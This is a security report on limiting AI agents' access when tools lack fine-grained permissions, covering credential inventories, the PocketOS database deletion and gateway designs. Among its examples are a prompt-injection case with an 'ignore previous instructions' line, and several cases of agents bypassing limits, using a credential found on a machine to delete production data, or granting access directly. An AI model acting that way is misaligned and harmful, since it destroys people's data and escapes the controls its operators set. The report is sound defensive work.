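# Enforcing least privilege on AI agents when the tool cannot: separate accounts, segmented environments and gateways

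## Least privilege and the tools that cannot express it

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a program or person should hold only the permissions the current job requires. Engineers have applied it to users, operating systems and servers for half a century. AI agents make it harder to apply. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and makes tool calls to complete a task. A tool is any system that an agent can call, such as a database, hosting platform, issue tracker or mail service. To give the agent access, someone provides a credential, which is a key, token or password that the tool accepts as proof that the caller may act.

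Often the tool offers no credential narrow enough for the agent's task. The agent may only need to post one comment, while the smallest permission available gives access to a whole project. Whoever runs the agent then has to limit its access from outside the tool, and anyone who reviews the setup has to judge whether that limit actually restricts the agent.

### Two principles and a lost billing file

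In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the standard statement of least privilege, that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In one of their examples, an airline reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the passenger list, but only for the flights that this clerk handles. Withholding the list from reservation clerks ensures that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. The rule limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, because only the few programs that held a privilege could have misused it.

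A companion principle in the same paper, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. The principle also gives designers a reason to distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published jointly by six national cyber security agencies in May 2026, describes a failure of this kind. In its scenario, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker then takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on the permission decisions it stored at start-up, the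 attacker can call sensitive account functions that should have required a fresh check each time.

Neither principle quite covers the "confused deputy" problem, named after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there collected statistics on its own use. To let it write the statistics file, the staff gave it permission to write any file in its home directory, which also held the billing records. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and Tymshare lost its billing information.

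A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence, and no way to state which one a given write relied on. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that both name a file and carry the right to use it. To have the compiler write to the billing file, the user would then have had to give it a capability for that file, which the user did not have.

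Least privilege would have saved the billing records, because the compiler needed to write only one file but had permission to write to a whole directory. It would not have removed the confusion, because a user could still have named the statistics file as the place for debugging output, as Hardy pointed out in an aside. Narrowing a deputy's permissions limits what it can destroy but does not settle on whose behalf it is acting.

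### How a tool decides on a call

When a tool receives a call, it matches the credential to an account, checks whether that account's permissions cover the request, and then carries out the request or refuses it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether that caller may take a particular action. A caller with a valid token can still lack the authority for a particular request.

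The lookup can hold an operation limit, which restricts what the caller may do, such as read or delete, and a resource limit, which restricts what the caller may act on, such as one project or one record. Least privilege requires both, attached to the right account. The request normally contains no information about the agent's task or the text that led it to make the call.

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling them. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026). A server provides a list of tools with descriptions, and the model picks one and produces a structured call. Software around the model sends the call and returns the result to the model. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 such tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

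MCP does not supply the permissions that a tool lacks. In the July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), tools are "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them by itself. Applications should, but are not required to, keep a human in the loop who can deny a call. Under the project's authorization rules (Model Context Protocol, 2026), servers should also tell the connecting program which scopes, or named permissions, a token needs, but scopes can only be as fine-grained as the permissions behind them. A server may also label a tool "read-only", but the connecting program must treat such labels as untrusted hints by default, according to a March 2026 post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool labeled "read-only" can still delete data if its credential allows deletion.

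### Four kinds of coarse permission

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. GitLab is a platform where software teams keep code and track issues. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Suppose an issue tracker cannot limit the agent to that access.

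A tool may offer only a single key that grants full access. An agent given that key to write a comment can also delete projects, change settings and perhaps create more keys. An agent used this sort of key to delete data at the software company PocketOS, as the next section discusses. Local tools can have the same defect even without a key. MCP servers often run with broad access to their host machine, according to research reviewed by Surapani and colleagues.

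Another tracker may limit which resources a key can reach but not which operations it can perform. The key works in only one project, but within that project it can edit and delete as well as comment. Similarly, an access key for an Azure storage account works for only that account, but it can read, write and delete data there. Azure also issues narrower credentials for the same storage, so the operator can use one of those instead, but other tools offer no narrower option.

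Other tools limit which operations an agent can perform but not which resources it can perform them on. An agent may be allowed only to comment, for example, but on every issue in every project. Gmail's read-only permission for outside applications prevents sending and deleting but gives access to every message in the mailbox. The six agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can read all meeting data when it needs only the requesting user's. Their most serious example of this kind is an agent that installs security patches and has write access to the whole file system. When a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it does both because its permissions allow it.

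Finally, a tool may have permissions narrow enough for the task but assign them only to a person or an application, with no way to give one agent fewer than another. An agent that uses a GitHub personal access token, for example, acts as the person who created the token. Several agents may also share a single credential, and the operator then cannot cut off one that misbehaves without cutting off the others. Microsoft warns in security guidance from July 2026 that shared secrets erase accountability and make revocation slow and incomplete.

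These defects add up across tools. Microsoft describes an agent with access to a mailbox, stored documents, support tickets and the company's code. Each connection seems harmless when reviewed alone, but together they let the agent link data across them and carry out a chain of steps that nobody approved. Permissions also grow over time. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first use only involves reading, then wants it to fix the problems it finds and grants more access than the fix requires.

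### Why broad permissions are worse in an agent's hands

Many ordinary scripts run with credentials far broader than they need, usually without incident. A nightly backup script with an unrestricted key makes the same few calls every night, and anyone worried about it can read the code. Its unused permissions are dangerous only if someone steals the key or the script has a bug.

An agent has no such fixed list of calls. A phone app usually has one purpose, so a reviewer can compare its code with the permissions it requests. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed program to analyse, because it in effect writes a new one for each request. The permissions it needs also change between requests. If the user's next instruction is to summarise issue 745, the agent should keep permission to read the issue but lose permission to comment. By then its working memory may hold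 text that strangers wrote on the issue page, so the new limits are better worked out elsewhere.

The second source of trouble is prompt injection, which is text placed in what an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. In the UK National Cyber Security Centre post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), technical director David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's line as one stretch of text, and may act on either.

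Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a field meant for data. Programmers fixed it with queries that keep the command and the data separate, so the database engine can never run the data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable" deputy, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. Hardy could repair his compiler by making it declare which authority it was using, but that repair would be unreliable for a model that cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from an attacker's. It is therefore sensible to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

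A developer also cannot simply forbid the agent to take instructions from what it reads, because some of those instructions are useful. An agent summarising an issue may find that it depends on a second issue, and do well to read that too. Tool documentation works by changing what the agent does. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a useful adjustment from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it shifts the task, but current agents have trouble establishing where an instruction came from.

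Agents also look for other routes when something blocks them, even with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes its model Claude getting around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. The company judged the real-world impact minimal, but the behavior still matters when setting permissions. Unlike a script, which stops or repeats itself when refused, an agent may try other calls that a broad credential allows, including ones its task doesn't need.

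### Why an instruction is not a limit

The easiest response is to write the limit into the prompt, such as "comment on issue 745 and touch nothing else." A capable model will usually comply, but it receives the instruction as text among other text, and the tool's credential still permits everything it did before.

A model follows a rule from its training or prompt with some probability, which depends on the input. Christodorescu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a guard that refuses 99% of forbidden requests, and point out that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made a hundred would get past that guard at least once about 63% of the time. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true figure could well be higher. A permission check in a tool can have bugs too, but its result doesn't depend on how the request to the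 model is worded.

An agent can break an instruction simply by misunderstanding the situation. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a web form but submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. The mistake would have been harmless if the session had lacked permission to submit. Microsoft lists relying on the belief that "the agent will only do X" among the common errors in deploying agents, and David C asks designers to focus on safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions. The later sections on gateways report experiments that compare prompts with enforced limits.

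### What the six agencies asked for

The May 2026 guidance from the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency, is the most official statement so far of what an enforced limit should look like. It starts from a scenario in which an organisation uses an agent to handle procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on this one's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The logs look legitimate because every action carries the name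 of a trusted agent.

This is the same pattern Hardy described, with money in place of billing records, and the agencies identify it by name. They recommend making each agent a distinct principal, an identity that can have permissions and be held accountable for their use, with its own unique keys or certificates. Its permissions should cover only the exact resources, operations and time period the task needs. A central decision point should verify identity and authority on every request, an older principle known as complete mediation. Operators should segment the environments where agents run, put high-risk agents in their own domains, and deny agents write access to logs. Even with these controls, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

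The guidance uses constructed scenarios and gives no measurements of how much each safeguard reduces the risk. The larger gap for this report is that its instruction to limit an agent to exact resources and operations assumes the tool has a setting for that limit. Where the tool has no such setting, the operator can enforce the limit outside the tool with separate accounts, segmented environments or gateways.

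A service account is an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. Giving each agent its own service account in the tool, with its own credential, lets the operator grant, trace and revoke that agent's access without affecting anyone else's. A segmented environment isolates a set of systems, data and network paths from all others, so that even a credential with unrestricted access reaches only what the operator has put there. A gateway is a program between the agent and the tool that checks each call before the tool receives it, and may change or refuse the call.

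## Working out what a credential can reach

Separate accounts, segmented environments and gateways each remove a different part of an agent's access, so the operator has to know what the agent can do now before choosing between them. The tool doesn't check what a credential is meant for, although people tend to describe credentials that way ("that's the key for the domains").

A credential is better described by its reach, the set of all pairs of operation and resource that it permits. Deleting the staging database is one pair, and deleting the production database is another. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) counts every pair that an agent can bring about, directly or through any credential or tool server it can get hold of. In the paper's running example, a coding assistant with an older kind of GitHub token can use about 40 tools,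 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarizing a single repository's open issues requires only two of those tools, both read-only, and access to that repository alone.

It makes sense to count every credential an agent could get hold of, because an agent at PocketOS did its damage with a token that nobody had given it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its production database, the one its customers relied on, with the hosting company Railway. A coding agent deleted that database on 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

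Founder Jer Crane published an account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours later. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for the disk that holds a service's data. Deleting it required an API token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains. The agent used it to send a single request, and Railway deleted the production volume.

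Crane blamed Railway for most of what followed. Railway had not warned, when the token was created, that a token made for domains could also delete volumes. The API required no confirmation and applied no environment limit, so an agent working on staging could destroy production data. Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so they were lost too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

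When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused the call. The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions against running destructive git commands unless the user requested them, but that rule had no effect on what the token permitted.

Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirmed that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume. He described four levels of credential on the platform: tokens for a whole account, for one workspace (a team's shared area) or for one project, and OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant selected permissions to an outside application. The token the agent used was account-wide, the broadest of the four. Abdelwahab conceded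 that the process didn't make clear which level to pick, and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required.

Railway also recovered the data. It keeps disaster backups off site, and according to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane's post came before the recovery, which explains much of the difference between the two accounts of the loss.

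Railway already knew about the missing safeguard. In August 2025, *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) announced that dashboard users could undo a volume deletion within 48 hours, but deletions through the API still took effect immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS case, a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported deleting the wrong production volume with the same API call. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the 48-hour window and that the deletion was permanent. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that API deletions could now be undone within 48 hours too. The change gives customers time to notice a mistake, but it doesn't restrict what any token can do.

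### What Railway's credentials limit now

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, and that each was "effectively root", meaning it gave unrestricted administrator access. But Abdelwahab wrote that the right scope had existed. Railway's current documentation, mainly *Public API* and *Scopes & User Consent*, partly supports both claims.

| Credential | Resource limit | Operation limit |
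|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access, in every workspace | None beyond the user's own permissions |
| Workspace token | One workspace | None listed |
| Project token | One environment in one project | None listed |
| OAuth grant | Workspaces or projects that the user selects | A whole role, such as viewer, member or admin |

Crane was therefore wrong about resources but right about operations, at least for the three kinds of token. A narrower token might have prevented the deletion, depending on which environment's domains it was meant to manage, but that is unclear from both accounts. A project token for staging could not have reached the production volume. But custom domains usually belong to the live service, and as far as the documentation shows, Railway had no token that could manage production domains without also allowing the agent to delete the production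 volume.

OAuth limits operations only by role. According to Railway's *Project Members* page, a viewer can only read. An editor can also create deployments and change settings, but cannot take destructive actions such as deleting a service or the project. The page doesn't mention volumes, so an operator would have to test whether an editor can delete one. No role is limited to managing domains.

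When mariocodesforfun asked on Railway's forum about read-only access, someone replied that a token should inherit its user's role, so a person could invite a second user with few permissions and create the token from that account. This workaround can't work for a workspace token, which authenticates as the workspace rather than as a person. Railway's *Access groups* therefore advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to workspace admin access.

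### Taking the inventory

An operator can work out what an agent can reach by listing its credentials and what each one permits, then compare that with a list of what the task needs.

The credential list should cover everything the agent holds or could find. It's best to search on the machine where the agent runs, logged in as the same operating-system user, because that user can open the same files. The search should include environment variables, settings files for command-line tools and MCP clients, deployment scripts, and code repositories with their history, where a deleted key may still be readable. A variable's name can help show what kind of token it holds. On Railway, RAILWAY_API_TOKEN holds an account or workspace token and RAILWAY_TOKEN holds a project token, according to an automated reply in *My manus ai cannot use my railway token to config*. Railway's command-line program also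 stores a login session on the machine, according to Railway's guide for agents.

A search of scripts and configuration files will often find credentials. About a quarter of developers put credentials directly into these files, according to a 1Password survey covered in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026). Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems and found that 19% used keys or tokens that never expired and were stored in the agents' own configurations.

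But a file search won't find everything. An agent that an employee builds inside a sales or project-tracking system often runs on that employee's OAuth grant, which the cloud service holds, so the operator has to look for those grants in each tool's account settings. Some tools require no credential. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 3,233 of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, about 41%, let any caller use their tools without a credential. An agent may also be able to pass a task to a second agent that runs on its own credentials, so the second agent's access belongs in the inventory too.

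For each credential, the operator records its type, owner, expiry date, location and stated purpose, but not the secret itself. Revoking credentials that nobody needs is the easiest improvement. If PocketOS had revoked its domain token when it wasn't in use, the token the agent found in that file would not have worked.

The next list records what each credential permits. It starts from the API schema, a machine-readable description of the operations that the API accepts. Railway lets a token holder download its schema. The download should include deprecated operations, which keep working until Railway removes them. Abdelwahab described the route that the PocketOS agent took as a "legacy endpoint". Because the schema covers everything the API can do, the operator has to make calls with a particular token to find out which operations it permits.

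Three harmless queries are enough to identify a Railway token. A query for the user's name and email works only with an account token. A query for a workspace's name works with that workspace's token, or with the account token of one of its members. The third query returns the project and environment that a project token belongs to.

When Railway refuses a query, it returns HTTP status 200, which normally means success, and puts the refusal in a list of errors inside the reply. A script that checks only the status will record refused calls as permitted. Underestimating a token's access is more dangerous, and this can happen with project tokens because they go in a different header from the other kinds. A test that sends one in the usual header will fail and make the token appear to have less access than it does.

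Reads are generally safe to test on real resources. Deletions aren't, so the operator can create a throwaway volume in a throwaway project and delete that. The operator then tries to read something the credential shouldn't reach, for example by using a staging token to read a production setting. If that read succeeds and the tool doesn't limit which operations a credential allows, it's prudent to assume a deletion would succeed there too.

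The tests should also cover systems that are supposedly unrelated to the credential. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Railway itself that October. The attacker stole a credential that Railway's build servers used, among other things, to store finished builds. Railway intended it only for build work, but its engineers had not established everything that would accept it. The attacker tried it on various internal systems, at first without success, until the system that scheduled the builds accepted it as a trusted client. Through that system the attacker read stored records of other customers' builds, including some of their secrets.

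A list of what a task needs has to be more specific than a list of tools. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for measuring the access that agent defences leave open, gives the example of a banking agent that must adjust a rent payment after reading the landlord's notice. The agent needs to read one file, list the scheduled payments and update payment 7. The notice also contains an attacker's instruction to redirect payment 6 to another account. Both updates use the same tool, so "may update payments" is too broad, and the list has to name the payment and the change. Surapani and colleagues would also have the operator specify how much of each result goes back to the model and how much authority a sub-agent receives.

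A log from a supervised trial run is a useful draft of this list, but it tends to include more access than the task needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time. The list also goes out of date with each new task. *SkillScope* (2026), which covers the packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, treats the same action as legitimate under one task and excessive under another.

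The operator subtracts the pairs that the task needs from the pairs that the credentials permit, and whatever remains is excess. The operator should also look for pairs that the task needs but no credential permits, because such a gap will eventually lead someone to issue a broader credential. In the Railway forum thread *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, the user jjao couldn't get a workspace token to work and solved the problem with an account-wide token after a reply recommended it.

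### How much excess agents carry

Several companies have published figures on excess access, though none of those below compares the permissions of deployed agents with what their tasks needed. Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* covers 2.4 million human workers with 3.6 billion permissions, 96% of which went unused. People may need some of those permissions for emergencies, but many could still be excess. This matters for agents because they often inherit people's access. Nudge Security found that many agents run on the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who set them up, and that the median organisation with any agents had seven, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026).

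Automated programs have shown the same pattern. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that run when code changes) had more privilege than they needed. They also cite a vendor's analysis of several clouds, which found that identities used only 1% of their permissions. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 18% of organisations had seriously excessive permissions on roles that Amazon's AI services could take on. That figure counts organisations, so it doesn't show how many agents used such a role.

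The Arrakis data comes closest to measuring excess access in agents themselves. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180, yet they kept their access. Some may run only once every three months, but an abandoned agent needs none of its access. Outsiders could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned web request.

Surveys record what people believe about their own systems. In the 1Password survey of 1,000 staff at large US firms, agents touched roughly twice as much data as anyone had approved. Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders, and IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports that 48.5% of organisations felt very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents least-privilege access. At least 15% were therefore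 very confident without giving their agents least-privilege access.

Most of these numbers come from companies that sell security products, and their customers are not a random sample. But the numbers show excess access consistently enough that it is sensible to start by assuming an agent has more access than it needs. An operator still has to take an inventory to learn how much more.

### A worked example with 240 pairs

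Suppose a hosting API has 40 operations and a customer has 6 environments, one of which is production. An account-wide token allows every operation in every environment, which makes 40 × 6 = 240 pairs of operation and environment. The agent only has to add and remove custom domains in production, so it needs 2 pairs and the other 238 are excess. A token for the production environment alone allows 40 pairs, of which 38 are excess. If a gateway holds that token and passes only the two domain operations, the agent can reach only the 2 pairs it needs.

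An agent's reach through the gateway depends on the credential behind it. With the account-wide token, a gateway that checks only the operation's name would allow the two domain operations in all six environments, or 12 operation-environment pairs. The gateway also has to be the agent's only route to the tool, so the token must stay off the agent's machine. A real API would be messier, because some operations, such as creating a new token, don't belong to any environment, and one environment may hold many volumes.

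The count gives every pair the same weight, so reading a deployment log counts as much as deleting the customer database. Sharma and colleagues weight each unneeded call by whether it is reversible and whom it affects. A reversible read or draft that affects only the user has a weight of 1, and a reversible action that affects a third party has a weight of 3. An irreversible action has a weight of 9 if it affects only the user and 27 if it affects a third party or moves money.

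If the 40 operations are 25 reads, 10 reversible changes and 5 permanent deletions, and every change or deletion affects the company's customers, then each read has a weight of 1, each reversible change 3 and each permanent deletion 27. The total for one environment is 25 + 30 + 135 = 190, and the two domain operations that the task needs account for 6 of that. The last column of the table shows what happens if the vendor makes deletions reversible, as Railway did, which lowers their weight from 27 to 3.

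| Arrangement | Pairs in reach | Excess pairs | Excess weight | Excess weight if deletions are reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account-wide token | 240 | 238 | 1,134 | 414 |
| Gateway with the account-wide token, checking only operation names | 12 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Token for production only | 40 | 38 | 184 | 64 |
| Gateway with the production token, passing two operations | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

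With the production token, the five deletions make up 13% of the excess pairs but 73% of the excess weight. Making them reversible leaves the count unchanged but cuts the weight by almost two thirds, provided someone notices a bad deletion within the 48 hours.

The weights are a convention. At 27 to 1, a hundred unneeded reads outweigh three permanent deletions, which few owners of a production database would accept. An operator can reasonably give such a deletion a weight of several hundred. The operator should also look at the worst single excess pair, because the total can be low even when it includes a pair the company could not survive.

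Some reads also deserve a weight far above 1, because nobody can take back data that an agent has disclosed. Parkinson and colleagues deliberately leave confidentiality out of their weights, which are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. They handle it with a separate rule that no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things. A read that returns another credential should count as everything that credential permits. Cooper and colleagues report that Railway's attacker obtained and decrypted stored variables from up to about 100,000 workspaces, and that the company believes the aim was to find and sell keys to AI services.

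### Choosing a remedy

Before building anything, it's worth checking whether the tool now offers a narrower credential. Until 2024, a personal token from the hosting company DigitalOcean could either read all of a team's resources or read and write all of them. The company then added permissions for particular actions, such as creating a server (DigitalOcean, 2024). In July 2026, the AI model platform Hugging Face introduced ready-made token types, including a read-only one, each with a summary of what the token can do (*Fine-Grained Token Presets*, 2026). Some other vendors still don't offer narrower credentials. Datta (2026) warns in *Railway's security incident* that anyone with a connection string for the database service Prisma Postgres can read and write the whole database, because the owner can't make the credential read-only or restrict it to certain tables.

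If the tool has no suitable setting, the remedy depends on which limit is missing. Remedies combine best when each supplies a limit the other lacks. In the worked example, the environment token reduces the reachable environments from six to one, and the gateway reduces the permitted operations from 40 to two. Two remedies that both limit resources would leave all 40 operations available. Separate backups should accompany any of these remedies because they allow deleted data to be restored, although they don't limit who can delete it.

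Sometimes the right decision is to refuse the agent the tool. The case for refusal is clearest when, after every available remedy, the credential still allows an irreversible action that the task doesn't need, and the organisation could not absorb the loss. A person can then do the task, or the agent can prepare the change for a person to carry out.

| What the inventory shows | Main remedy | What to combine it with | When to refuse the agent the tool |
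|---|---|---|---|
| The tool offers a narrower credential than the agent has | Issue the narrower one and revoke the other | A gateway, if the narrower one still permits serious harm | Not for this reason alone |
| One key opens everything | A gateway that holds the key and passes only listed operations on listed resources | A separate account or installation that contains only what the task needs | The agent must hold the key itself, and the tool contains something irreplaceable |
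| The tool limits resources but not operations | A credential for the smallest possible resource, behind a gateway that limits operations | A copy of the data in place of the original, where the task allows it | The gateway can't tell the needed operation from a destructive one |
| The tool limits operations but not resources | A separate mailbox, project or workspace that holds only the task's data | A gateway that checks resources, if the data can't move | The remaining data is confidential, and neither remedy is possible |
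| Permissions attach only to people, or several agents share a key | A service account for each agent, with the lowest role that works | A gateway, if that role still exceeds the task | Agents must share a key that can change production data, and nobody could tell which one acted |
| Each credential is narrow, but together they join private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out | Separate agents in segmented environments | Egress control, which restricts the outside addresses a machine may contact | One agent must have all three, and no person or rule checks what leaves |
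| Nobody can establish what the credential permits | The remedy for a key that opens everything | Tests in a throwaway account | Money or production data lies behind the credential, and no safe test exists |

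## Giving each agent its own account

A separate account needs less new infrastructure than the other remedies, because the tool already checks every call against some account's permissions. The operator only changes which account the agent uses. The tool's roles stay as coarse as before, but the operator can assign the agent the lowest one and decide which projects, folders or mailboxes to share with it.

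### Setting up the account

Suppose a company keeps 40 projects in an issue tracker with three roles. Viewers can read, editors can also edit, and administrators can also delete. An agent reads 12 of the projects each morning and writes a digest. If it runs on an administrator's key, it can read, edit and delete in all 40 projects, which gives it a reach of 40 × 3 = 120 pairs of operation and project. If the operator instead gives the agent its own viewer account and shares only those 12 projects with it, its reach falls to 12 pairs. Some tools show certain projects to every new member, so it's worth logging in as the new account to check which projects it can see before relying on that number.

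An agent with several functions should have an account, or at least a credential, for each. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry group, describes an invoice-processing agent with one credential to read invoices, another to read purchase orders, and a third to make payments within strict limits. Elsewhere in the paper, a similar agent has broad write access to the financial systems through a shared account, and an injected instruction leads it to alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments. In the first design, the credentials for invoices and purchase orders are read-only, but the agent still holds the payment credential, so an instruction hidden in an invoice could still trigger a payment within the limits. The coalition's design therefore has the payment system itself check the amount and the supplier.

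Each account also needs a person responsible for it. Microsoft recommends a written statement of what the agent may do and why, with a named owner who approves changes and responds to incidents. It also suggests building roles around small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, because roles built around teams tend to end up with unrelated permissions.

The six cyber security agencies want every agent to have a distinct identity, but that doesn't require a new account for every task. Microsoft advises keeping the account stable and limiting how long its permissions last. The agent normally has a minimal role, receives one with more permissions for a particular workflow, and returns to the minimal role when the workflow ends. If the tool can't expire a role automatically, the operator can schedule a job to remove it. The operator should also check that disabling the account cancels existing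 tokens, since some tools only block new logins.

### Credentials that expire

A separate account with a permanent key is still easy to misuse, because the key works for anyone who finds it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that a static API key doesn't prove who is presenting it. Using a token that expires after ten minutes reduces this risk, because someone who finds it the next day can't use it.

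The agent then needs a way to get the next token. If it uses a stored password, the operator has only replaced one permanent secret with another. Workload identity avoids the stored secret by letting a running program prove what it is. The best-known standard is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. When the agent starts, a service on its machine checks facts about the process, such as which system account it runs under or which software image it came from. If these match a registered agent, the service issues a short-lived certificate or token. The agent presents this credential to an authorization server, which issues a short-lived token for the tool.

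For higher-risk agents, the coalition would also check that the loaded code and model match a signed list. This would catch a swapped model but not a prompt injection, because an agent that has read an attacker's instructions still runs the approved code and model.

Many coarse tools accept only their own permanent keys. Workload identity can then protect access to the operator's key store, but whatever calls the tool still has to use the permanent key. NIST also mentions tokens tied to a cryptographic key that the caller must prove it holds, so a copied token is useless without that key. This works only with tools that check the proof.

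### Splitting reading from writing

Suppose the digest agent also has to post its digest in one of the 12 projects. If the tracker applies one role across a whole account, the operator has to make the agent an editor everywhere, which gives it 12 × 2 = 24 pairs. With two accounts, one can be a viewer on all 12 projects and the other an editor on just one. Together they can read 12 projects and edit one, which makes 13 pairs. If the tracker lets the role vary by project, one account can do this.

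Separate accounts also let the operator deny write access to the process that reads strangers' text. OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote servers, has worked this way since 2002. Its server must process messages from anyone on the network, but also needs administrator rights to check passwords and start sessions. When one process did both, a bug in the code that read the messages could give a stranger control of the machine. The developers moved most of that code into a process with its own unprivileged system account, confined to an empty directory. A second process keeps the administrator rights and accepts only a short list of requests from the first, such as checking a password, each only at the appropriate stage of the login. A stranger who takes over the first process can do little beyond making those requests.

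The operating system had no permission for "handle network messages but don't act as administrator", so the developers separated the two with different accounts. The same approach works for an agent if one process reads the issues with the viewer account and a separate process, which never receives the issues, posts with the editor account.

The connection between the two processes then matters most. If the reader can send the writer arbitrary text, that text can include an injected instruction. It's safer to limit the reader to fixed fields, such as an issue number and one of four status labels, and have ordinary code check them before the writer acts. A digest needs free text, so an attacker might still influence its wording, but the fixed code would choose where to post it. If one process holds both credentials, the total is still 13 pairs, but an injected instruction can use all of them.

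Product leader Vivek Vuppala describes a similar split in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant that filed requests for access to company systems. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly. In his proposed design, the agent's connection can only check who has access. A separate service holds the credential for granting access, which the agent never sees. The service takes the account, dashboard and access level from the approved record, so nothing the agent writes can alter them.

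Splitting access between accounts works only if the tool has a read-only role, or can at least share different projects with different accounts. If every account can write to everything, a separate account doesn't restrict the agent, and the operator needs a gateway or a copy of the data for the agent to read.

### Acting as itself or for a user

The digest agent works alone, so it needs only its own account. An assistant that answers employees' questions about the same projects acts on behalf of the employee asking, so the operator has to decide whether it should access the tool under its own identity or the employee's.

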